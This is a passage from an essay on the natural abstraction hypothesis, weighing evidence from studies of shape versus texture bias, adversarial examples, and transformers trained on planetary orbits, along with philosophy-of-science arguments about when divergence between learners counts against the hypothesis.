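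The prediction about larger networks was therefore wrong for single units, but it remains open for features. Researchers could test it by training networks of different widths on the same pictures, extracting their features with dictionaries of the same size, and checking whether the narrower networks' features are still more confused than the wider networks' features.

### Cats with elephant skin

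Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) relied on shape or texture to classify objects. CNNs scan a picture for the same small patterns at every position, and these had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The researchers used an algorithm to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, making 1,280 pictures with conflicting cues from 160 pictures of objects and 48 textures. People and networks then sorted these pictures into 16 categories.

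The result is a shape bias,

b = n_s / (n_s + n_t),

where n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t is the number that match the texture. All other answers are ignored. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). AlexNet was the least accurate classifier of the four, yet it was the most like people, which is the reverse of what a network climbing out of the valley should show.

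The 2021 summary explained the mismatch by noting that humans evolved with moving scenes, where a large orange shape leaping from the bushes matters more than its fur pattern. People also build a three-dimensional model of what they see, while classifiers learn from flat snapshots. The summary therefore predicted that networks trained on video would rely more on shape.

Geirhos and colleagues had already shown that training data could change the bias. They repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer revealed the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, although its design and number of parameters were the same as before.

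They also showed why ordinary training gives a network little reason to use shape. A modified ResNet-50 that was limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, and could not combine them into larger shapes, still had the right ImageNet label among its top five answers 70% of the time. On the repainted pictures this fell to 10%. Every photograph had exposed the original network to shapes, but it lacked an incentive to use them.

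The prediction about video has some support. *Self-supervised video pretraining yields robust and more human-aligned visual representations* (2022) describes VITO, a ResNet-50-based network trained on video clips chosen to show the same kinds of objects as ImageNet. The researchers measured how closely each network's pattern of right and wrong answers matched people's, beyond chance, on pictures that require shape recognition. VITO scored 0.42, against 0.33 for a ResNet-50 trained on labelled photographs. But R3M, another network trained on video, scored only 0.05, probably because its first-person clips showed too few of the objects in the test. VITO also had an unusual mechanism for choosing which parts of a picture to attend to, so training on video may not explain all of its advantage.

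Learning about depth also increased shape bias in DINOv2, a family of vision networks trained without labels. *Enhancing 2D Representation Learning with a 3D Prior* (2024) gave the networks an extra task of reconstructing scenes in three dimensions, and shape bias rose more in the larger ones. Greater capacity may therefore help a network benefit from better training, even if it doesn't remove texture bias by itself.

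The best-known evidence for scale is ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports that it reached a shape bias of 87%, when most networks scored between 20% and 30%. But the model was also trained on about four billion images, so the result can't show whether size or data made the difference.

*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) compares CLIP models of different sizes trained on the same data. CLIP models learn to match pictures with captions. The larger model had a shape bias of 54%, 9 points lower than the smaller one's. It also divided pictures into finer patches, so size may not have caused the drop, but greater size did not guarantee an improvement.

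The strongest evidence against the capacity explanation comes from *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025). They trained a ResNet-50 on pictures filtered to imitate human sight from birth to age 25, starting with blur, low contrast and weak colour and gradually becoming clearer. Ordinary training on 1.5 million pictures gave a shape bias of 34%. The strongest version of this "visual diet" gave 90%, higher than that of any of the much larger networks they tested.

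The strongest diets somewhat reduced accuracy. A milder version reached a shape bias of 70% and was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network, at 65.0% against 63.0%. Contrast mattered most. Changing only contrast over time gave a shape bias of 73%, while changing only blur gave 41%. The same stages worked less well in random order than in the human sequence.

The benefit extended beyond the original test. In scenes arranged to hide simple outlines, the network with the strongest diet identified 36% of the outlines, against 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 17% for a large vision transformer. A balanced version of the diet also raised the shape bias of eight other designs, including transformers. This makes it unlikely that convolution was the main cause of the original bias, as the 2021 summary and one of its readers suspected.

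A network can also encode shape information without using it to classify images. In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) looked for shape information inside CNNs instead of relying on their outputs. The networks learned most of it in the first few passes through the training data and stored it mainly in their last few layers. So at least some of the divergence came from how networks used their concepts, rather than which concepts they had.

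### Was it really texture?

Later researchers have questioned whether the original test measured texture bias. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the test's textures often contained colours and pieces of outline, and that they filled the background as well as the object. Human participants also answered by clicking on icons that showed each object's outline, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

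Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead of making two kinds compete. They smoothed pictures to weaken texture while keeping most edges. To disrupt shape, they cut pictures into squares and shuffled them. They used nine large squares to break up the overall shape and 36 smaller ones to break up local shapes, such as the parts of an object. The table gives each learner's accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of its accuracy on the originals.

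| Learner | Parameters (millions) | Texture smoothed | 36 squares shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 98% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 25.6 | 80% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 25.6 | 87% | 62% |
| EfficientNet | 30.0 | 89% | 24% |
| Vision transformer | 86.6 | 92% | 64% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 86.6 | 95% | 76% |

Losing local shape reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-50 with basic training far more than losing texture did. Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. This is a fair reading, but the network still depended on texture more than people do. It lost a fifth of its accuracy when texture was smoothed, while people lost almost nothing.

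Better training closed 70% of the gap between ResNet-50 and people on the shuffled pictures, without adding parameters. EfficientNet was slightly larger than either ResNet and did worse than both. Of the two equal-sized transformers, the one trained with captions matched people almost exactly. Modern training often blanks out parts of pictures, which is a bit like shuffling them, so some of the gain may come from practice with similar distortions.

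Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) raised a different objection in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. Shape bias is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%, even though a preference between two cues means little if the network can barely recognise either. On the original pictures, CNNs choosing from all of ImageNet's labels recognised only 4% of shapes and 21% of textures on average.

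Kim and colleagues made new pictures that each contain one clear cue, and scored the two cues separately. If r_i is the position of the correct label in the network's ranking for picture i, the sensitivity to a cue is

(1/N) Σ 1/r_i,

where N is the number of pictures. A correct label in second place counts as 1/2, and one in hundredth place counts as 1/100. By this measure, texture made up 49% of a standard ResNet-50's combined sensitivity. The original test had put its texture preference at 77%. The new pictures use different objects for shape and texture, such as clocks and strawberries, so they show which cues a network can use more clearly than which it would choose in a conflict.

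Across 32 versions of ResNet-50 with different training, the more accurate networks tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture. This comes closer to supporting the limited-learner explanation, because the weaker networks had less of each concept rather than a different one. Kim and colleagues also directly reduced the capacity of trained networks by storing their numbers with less and less precision, from 32 bits down to 2. Sensitivity to both cues fell, but shape bias rose, so the original test gave the misleading impression that these damaged networks were becoming more human.

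Equally accurate networks can differ in how well they use the overall arrangement of a shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tests this with pairs of pictures made from the same small patches in different arrangements, so that only the arrangement shows which object is present. Transformers trained without labels or with captions did best, and equally accurate ones trained only on labels did worse, so lower accuracy can't explain the difference.

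Texture bias came largely from the training data, not from limited model capacity. The divergence was also smaller than it first appeared, because the test produced part of it.

### Adversarial examples

If adversarial examples belong in the valley for the reason Olah gave, they are mistakes that a stronger network would stop making. The 2021 summary also considered an explanation less favorable to the hypothesis, based on an experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues. They altered pictures so that only fragile features still predicted the labels. Tiny changes can reverse such features, which usually mean nothing to people. Networks of different designs trained on these pictures still did well on ordinary ones.

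The fragile features therefore carry real information, and different networks can all use them. This is strange evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because it suggests that networks converge with one another but not with people. Partial learning doesn't explain the difference from people, since the networks use information that people miss.

A simple example shows why more capacity may not help. Suppose a learner must tell two equally common classes apart using two independent features. The sturdy feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The fragile one averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best classifier gives the fragile feature 40 times as much weight and is right 98.7% of the time, but its accuracy falls to 8% if an attacker can shift each feature by 0.2. A classifier that uses only the sturdy feature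 is right 84% of the time, and still 79% under attack. More parameters would not change the best classifier's weights, because training rewards only accuracy on ordinary examples.

The summary's own explanation was similar. It argued that the arrangement of the training data leads classifiers to separate categories along directions that mean nothing to people, and agreed that adding more data would not completely solve the problem. This is a reasonable account of the mismatch, but it has little to do with weak models.

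Fragile features also raise a problem for Wentworth's test of which information matters far away. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose a feature is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by either +1 or −1. Random changes of size ε typically move this sum by √150,528 · ε, or about 388ε. An attacker who chooses the direction of every change can move it by 150,528ε, which is 388 times as far. A feature can therefore survive ordinary noise, and remain useful for predicting distant things, while being very easy to attack. The argument that noise leaves few good summaries may not rule out such features.

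Scale has not removed adversarial examples. Lu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that vision systems remained highly vulnerable to attack despite their dramatic growth. ViT-22B handled unfamiliar and distorted pictures better than earlier networks, but resisting an attacker who searches for the most damaging change is a different ability.

Changes in training have done more to make networks resemble people. One method, adversarial training, trains a network on pictures altered to fool it. In the comparison that included VITO, this raised a ResNet-50's match with people's pattern of right and wrong answers from 0.33 to 0.39. Zimmermann and colleagues found that it also made artificial pictures designed to activate a single unit more helpful to people. But Kim and colleagues found no significant change in the balance between shape and texture, so a network can become harder to fool without becoming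 more human in every way. Lu and colleagues reported that their visual diet also improved resistance to attacks.

Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan gave their classifiers each picture as a stack of copies at different resolutions and required them to classify the copies consistently. A faint pattern only in the finest detail was then no longer enough to change the answer. These classifiers are the main example in Kulveit's *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*.

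These classifiers can still be fooled, but the changes that fool them make sense to people. An attack turns a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and using the cloud's white areas as snow, and an elephant into a dinosaur by colouring it green and adding spikes. It would be a stronger test to show such pictures to people who don't know the intended answer and ask what the changes suggest, rather than pick out striking examples.

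A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis could answer Kulveit's example by saying that an ordinary classifier is too narrow to count, since it only has to label photographs. A more general learner would see the same objects from near and far, in fog and in poor light, so it would have to recognise them at many resolutions anyway. This reply attributes the divergence to the narrow task instead of the model's small size. If this is right, systems that have to act in varied surroundings should become harder to fool with meaningless patterns, even if nobody trains them to resist attacks.

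## When should divergence still count against the hypothesis?

Few generalisations outside basic physics hold without exception. For example, if demand for a product rises while supply stays the same, its price goes up, unless the government has fixed the price or something else interferes. Philosophers call this a ceteris paribus law, from the Latin for "other things being equal". Earman and Roberts (1999) saw little hope of listing everything that could interfere with such a law.

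According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, capable learners will share abstractions unless one of them lacks capacity, data, training, senses or incentive, or has made a mistake. Despite the long list of exceptions, people can still test the hypothesis if its defenders have to show that an exception applies when learners diverge.

### Good and bad repairs

In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's laws predicted. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each kept the laws, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and worked out where it had to be. Observers in Berlin found Neptune in 1846, within a degree of the position Le Verrier had predicted. Mercury strayed too, so Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, close to the sun. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades without success, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's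 orbit with a new theory of gravity.

The unseen planets were auxiliary hypotheses, extra assumptions that connect a theory to observations. Gershman (2019) uses Neptune to show that such assumptions can lead to discoveries as well as protect a theory from refutation. But a failed prediction shows only that the theory and its auxiliary hypotheses can't all be true, not which of them is wrong.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed that a good repair to a theory makes new predictions, some of which come true, while a bad one only explains away the failure. "This network was too small" can be a good repair if it implies, for example, that a wider network trained on the same pictures will have the missing concept. The claim that larger networks would have clearer neurons made a new prediction of this kind, but the prediction failed.

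In 1995 Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey set a related condition for laws that hold "other things being equal". Such a law is not empty if each exception can be explained by an independent factor that also explains something else. For example, Neptune explained both why Uranus strayed from its predicted path and a point of light seen through a telescope. A network's small size would meet this condition as an explanation for a missing concept if it also explained why the network does badly on tasks that need that concept.

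A later reply proved that almost any proposed law meets this condition. One example is the silly law that, other things being equal, playing the piano makes it rain. Usually it doesn't rain, but there is always a reason, such as dry air, which also explains why the laundry dries quickly. The law therefore meets the condition, even though there is no sign that playing the piano makes a difference when the air is damp. Likewise, a defender of natural abstractions has to show more than that the learners that diverge are weak. Learners should converge when the weakness is gone, and they should do so more than we would expect if the hypothesis were false.

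### Dividing the blame

Probability theory gives a rough idea of how much a divergence should matter. Suppose someone gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.6 and then compares two learners. If the hypothesis is false, the learners diverge with probability 0.8. If it is true, they diverge with probability 0.8 when at least one of them is limited in a relevant way, but only 0.1 when neither is. These numbers are purely illustrative. If ℓ is the probability of a relevant limit, whether or not the hypothesis is true, then

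P(divergence | hypothesis true) = 0.8ℓ + 0.1(1 − ℓ).

| Probability of a relevant limit | Confidence before | After divergence | After convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

Divergence is serious evidence against the hypothesis when the learners are probably not limited, but it hardly matters when they probably are. The strength of convergence as evidence also depends on ℓ. Convergence multiplies the odds in favour of the hypothesis by 1.35 in the first row (0.27/0.2) and by 4.15 in the second (0.83/0.2). Results from weak models are therefore little evidence either way, and a defender who dismisses divergence between them can't make much of their convergence.

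The defender also needs evidence for ℓ besides the divergence. Limited learners diverge more often, so someone who put the chance of a limit at 0.1 should raise it after seeing divergence, but only to 0.19. Raising it to 0.9 would take further evidence, such as a poor test score.

Testing more weak models doesn't help much if they all share the same limit. If there is a 0.9 chance that a whole family of models has some limit, confidence in the hypothesis never falls below about 0.57, however many pairs from that family diverge, because the shared limit would explain every divergence.

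Strevens (2001), in *The Bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses*, isolated this kind of damage. Suppose a hypothesis h and an auxiliary a together rule out what someone has just observed, so they can't both be true. If nothing else about the observation matters, the probability of h becomes

P(h | not both) = P(h) · (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) · P(h)).

If the natural abstraction hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.6, and the claim that the learners have no relevant limit starts at only 0.1, divergence lowers the hypothesis to 0.57. If the claim about the learners starts at 0.9 instead, the hypothesis falls to 0.13, while that claim falls only to 0.78. The claim that starts with the lower probability loses more. Divergence therefore counts much more against the hypothesis when there is good evidence that the learners are capable.

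### Knowing and showing

A learner may also have a concept that a test fails to reveal. To address this, Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrowed from linguistics and psychology the distinction between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does when tested).

Removing an obvious obstacle can reveal hidden knowledge or confirm a real difference. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but when psychologists showed them puppet shows, they stared longer at objects that floated without support, apparently because they expected the objects to fall. Their poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him American Sign Language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but still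 never learned the grammar.

Firestone recommended giving machines human limits, giving people the limits of machines, or fitting the task to each. In one experiment, researchers altered pictures to fool networks whose input passed through a simulated retina, and the pictures also fooled people who saw them briefly. In another, people labeled meaningless-looking patterns by choosing from a list of a network's own labels, and they agreed with the network more often than chance. People's accuracy also drops sharply when they see too small a patch of a picture, while networks' accuracy had seemed to decline gradually. In a third experiment, networks showed the same sharp drop when researchers chose the patches to suit the networks.

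One difference remained in a task people find trivial, judging whether two shapes are the same. Nine convolutional networks performed at or near chance. Sharper eyesight could not explain people's advantage, and the networks had only two answers to choose from, so Firestone took this to be a deep difference between people and the networks of the time. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models.

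The excuse that a concept is present but hidden differs from the limited-learner explanation, which assumes that the concept is missing. A better test should find a hidden concept without further training, but no test should find a missing one until the learner gets whatever it lacked. A defender of the hypothesis can use either excuse but has to say which one applies, because they predict different results.

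### Tests for an excuse

The most basic requirement is to measure a learner's competence without looking at its representations. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) argues that scientists can test auxiliary hypotheses in their own right and let the results guide them. The auxiliary hypothesis here, that the learner is limited, is easy to test. Divergence would count against the natural abstraction hypothesis if a learner did well on a wide range of tasks, including some that seem to need a certain concept, and still lacked that concept. A defender could fairly reply that the tasks don't require the concept, and then name a task the learner should fail.

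Critics should also compare learners of equal competence. If two equally capable learners diverge as much as a strong one and a weak one do, weakness is a poor explanation for the divergence. But models with equal scores can have different abilities. Two models that each answer half the questions correctly may never be right on the same question, whereas two that each answer 90% correctly must both be right on at least 80% of the questions. A defender can therefore fairly ask critics to compare models that get the same questions right, at a high level of accuracy, and on hard inputs as well as easy ones.

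A better test is to relax the limit and measure the gap again. The hypothesis's defender names the missing resource, and the experimenter supplies more of it while changing nothing else. Both then check whether the learners have become more alike, using a score calibrated against chance. If competence rises but the gap stays the same, the explanation has failed. The defender may reply that a second limit was also keeping the learners apart, which is often true in practice, but confidence in the hypothesis should still fall with each failed test. Suppose the gap has a 0.7 chance of shrinking if the hypothesis is true and a 0.3 chance if it is false. One failure then lowers confidence from 0.6 to 0.39, and a second lowers it to 0.22.

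The kind of divergence matters as much as its size. Finding a subset should raise confidence in the hypothesis, and finding a blended feature should lower it. In the earlier example with a 0.9 chance of a limit, suppose that if the hypothesis is true, three quarters of divergences between limited learners and half of those between unlimited learners are subsets. If it is false, suppose only a quarter of all divergences are subsets. The rest are blends. Finding a subset then raises confidence from 0.60 to 0.80, and finding a blend lowers it from 0.60 to 0.32. Learning only that the learners diverged lowered it to 0.58.

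To tell the two apart, experimenters have to look for particular concepts rather than rely on a score. If capable learners settled on many different blends of two concepts, that would directly contradict the discreteness claim. A defender could fairly reply that limited capacity caused the blending, as in feature hedging, or that both concepts are still recoverable from the mixture, as in superposition. Experimenters can check the first reply by widening the learner and the second by trying to extract the concepts.

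Finally, both sides should decide how much divergence to tolerate before they see the result. For two estimates of a coin's bias, the tolerance can be calculated from the number of flips, but nobody has a comparable formula for networks. *Contrapositive Natural Abstraction* set out to find a limit on how far two models' abstractions can differ, given the models' accuracy and how much computation they use, and to determine whether much larger models always contain the abstractions of smaller ones. The author later moved on to other work.

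A practical substitute is to train the same network several times from different random starts and use the differences between the copies as the tolerance. If two networks of different designs differ much more than the copies do, the excess counts against the hypothesis unless the defender can explain it. The defender can fairly dispute how the tolerance is calculated before the comparison, but not loosen it afterwards. Large differences between the copies, like those between the small CIFAR-10 classifiers, can also be a problem for the defender, because the copies share the same design and data, so neither can explain why they differ.

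Wentworth says the hypothesis would be falsified if two generally capable learners in the same environment did not converge. Such a case would be convincing if it passed these tests.

### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, reported a divergence that looks hard to excuse. Kepler had described the planets' orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus. Newton then explained the ellipses by a force between any two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r,

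F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where G is a constant. The same law covers moons, comets and falling apples. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that had learned to predict orbits would also acquire Newton's mechanics.

A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next positions of planets from about 20 billion tokens of simulated data. The data covered 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, with positions recorded at intervals of a week or six months. The model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

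Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further on new tasks, to see how it would extend a few examples to new cases. In one test, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, they trained it on force magnitudes from thousands of simulated systems, then used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples of the predictions and got five different formulas. None was Newton's, and three did not include distance.

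The examples contained enough information to do better. With a very simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities and relied on the two most similar cases it had seen, the same program found Newton's law in all five samples. The transformer still failed on an easier version of the task with only two bodies of similar mass, where its predictions fitted a force proportional to m₁e⁻ʳ.

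A broader test gave similar results. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets, each based on a different simple function of the planets' true state, and trained a separate copy of the network on each. If the network relied on that state, each copy should give similar answers for similar states. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

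They also tested three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's path, with the force filled in at ten of 450 moments, and asked it to estimate the rest. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces. Most of the estimates were poor, but the models probably had a concept of gravity and failed to show it, like the infants with their toys. The models' training text presumably explained gravity many times.

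Board games make it easier to see what a network learns instead. Vafa and colleagues trained several networks to predict moves in Othello. More than 99% of the networks' top predictions were legal, but when a network had to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. The networks also tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same moves. On a measure of how strongly a network distinguishes two boards, the transformer scored 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different ones.

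Anyone who knows the board can work out the legal moves, so a representation of the moves alone is nested in a representation of the board. Training a network to predict legal moves rewards it only for representing those moves. The Othello result is therefore a fair example of partial learning through lack of incentive, but the difference between the two scores is modest, so the network did retain some information beyond the legal moves.

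### Giving the network less memory

The orbit network may have been limited in a similar way. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by changing how such a network is built and trained, starting with how it receives positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only partially. The best linear readout of a bin's true position from the network's internal code had an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Such inaccurate distances would make it harder for the network to learn a force that depends on distance.

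If limited capacity was to blame, a wider network should have had a better map. Liu and colleagues tested this on a simpler task, predicting a point that swings back and forth. The error of the map was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Width stopped helping at about eight dimensions. With 7,000 bins, going from 32 dimensions to 768 brought little improvement and may have done harm, while cutting the bins to 128 helped dramatically. So lack of room was the wrong excuse.

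Liu and colleagues then removed the bins and gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors built up until predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding a little random noise to the positions during training fixed this. The new networks predicted orbits better than the ones with bins but still did not represent the force precisely.

What finally produced an accurate force was less memory. When a network could look back over 100 positions, a linear readout recovered the force with an R² of about 0.9. When it could see only two, the R² rose to about 0.999. The reason is simple. For a short time step Δt,

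x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where x is the planet's position and a is its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, so a network with only two positions needs the force to know how much the path bends.

The network with the longer memory had instead learned the size, shape and direction of the ellipse, which could be read from its activations with an R² of about 0.998, compared with about 0.9 for the network that saw two positions. Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian network also predicted better, because fitting a curve to many points reduces the effect of noise.

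This is the reverse of the usual excuse, that a network diverges because it has too little capacity or training. The network with fewer resources represented Newton's force, and the one with more resources moved away from it while becoming more accurate. The two networks were not equally competent, but the one that lacked the accurate force predicted better.

A defender can reasonably reply, however, that the two descriptions contain the same information for planets that circle the same sun in the same direction. A planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, and the ellipse and the planet's place on it determine its velocity. The two descriptions therefore arrange the same information differently, as the shuffled classifiers do, and neither is a subset or a blend of what the other contains.

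The ellipse may even be a better summary than the force by Wentworth's test of what matters far away. It stays the same unless something disturbs the planet, and anyone can work it out from a long enough stretch of the orbit, whereas the force at one moment mainly helps to predict the next. Force becomes more useful when the same law has to cover different suns, moons and falling apples, but Liu and colleagues' networks were trained only on single planets around one kind of sun. Harwood similarly argued in *Abstractions are not Natural* that an agent whose goals require only Newton's mechanics may never learn general relativity, even if it is the objectively right way to think about gravity.

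This reply defends the hypothesis against the orbit experiments on the grounds that the task is narrow, an exception that Wentworth's condition about general-purpose capabilities allows. It is less help to anyone who expects networks to arrive at the concepts people use, because Liu and colleagues got the human concept by imposing a particular constraint. Kulveit's version of the hypothesis would predict that result.

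### Was the force there all along?

Another reply is that Vafa and colleagues damaged the concept while looking for it. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models* and compared several ways of finding the force. Some methods fitted a small readout to the trained network's activations without changing the network, while others trained the network further, as Vafa and colleagues had done. The researchers tested every method on 50 sets of orbits unlike the training data.

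| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout from the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear readout from the unchanged network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Small nonlinear readout from the unchanged network | 0.88 | 22.5% |
| Last layer trained further | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Whole network trained further | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The unchanged network held a good deal of information about the force, and further training destroyed most of it. The internal codes for speed and distance from the sun weakened, while the code for mass survived. Internò and colleagues attribute this to narrow training examples, which all had a sun of the same mass.

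That explanation fits the test on our solar system, which has only one sun. It fits less well with the test that produced five different laws, because Vafa and colleagues drew those examples from systems with suns of many masses.

Further training can also mislead in the other direction. Internò and colleagues studied networks that simulate exploding stars and predict the explosions badly. Readouts from the unchanged networks recovered almost nothing about the total internal energy, with correlations of about 0.2 or less. When the whole network was trained further, the correlation was 0.71. The network had learned about the energy during the test, so the higher correlation is little evidence of what it represented before.

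A successful readout doesn't settle the matter either because, as Vafa and colleagues point out, many quantities may be readable from a network's activations, and a readout can't show which of them the network uses. Force is a function of position, so if a network stores positions in enough different ways, a linear readout can approximate the force even if the network never uses it. The readout from raw positions is a useful control, but a readout from an untrained network of the same design would be a stricter one. An experimenter could also alter the part of the activations that encodes the force and see whether the predicted orbit changes accordingly.

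The two replies also show why researchers have to set a tolerance first. Internò and colleagues treat a correlation of 0.91, which corresponds to an R² of at most about 0.83, as evidence that their network encodes Newton's law. Liu and colleagues found an R² of about 0.9 in their networks with long memories and regarded the force as only partly captured. The experiments differ in many ways, but by these numbers Internò and colleagues' network represented the concept no better than Liu and colleagues' networks did.

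The orbit study therefore rules out some explanations for the divergence but does little to weaken the hypothesis. The network was good at its task, and extra width did not help in Liu and colleagues' simpler experiments. Lack of incentive remains a good explanation, because predicting regular orbits rewards learning ellipses at least as much as learning forces. If a narrow task counts as a limit, the result belongs in the first row of the earlier table, where divergence lowers confidence only from 0.60 to 0.58.

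The narrow-task explanation makes a new prediction, as Lakatos would require. A network that also had to predict comets passing close to planets, moons, and spacecraft firing their engines could no longer rely on a fixed ellipse for each body. If it learned to predict all of these well, with no reduction in its memory, it should represent forces accurately, or something from which forces are easy to compute. If changing its activations showed that it was using an unrelated set of variables instead, the narrow-task explanation would have failed too.
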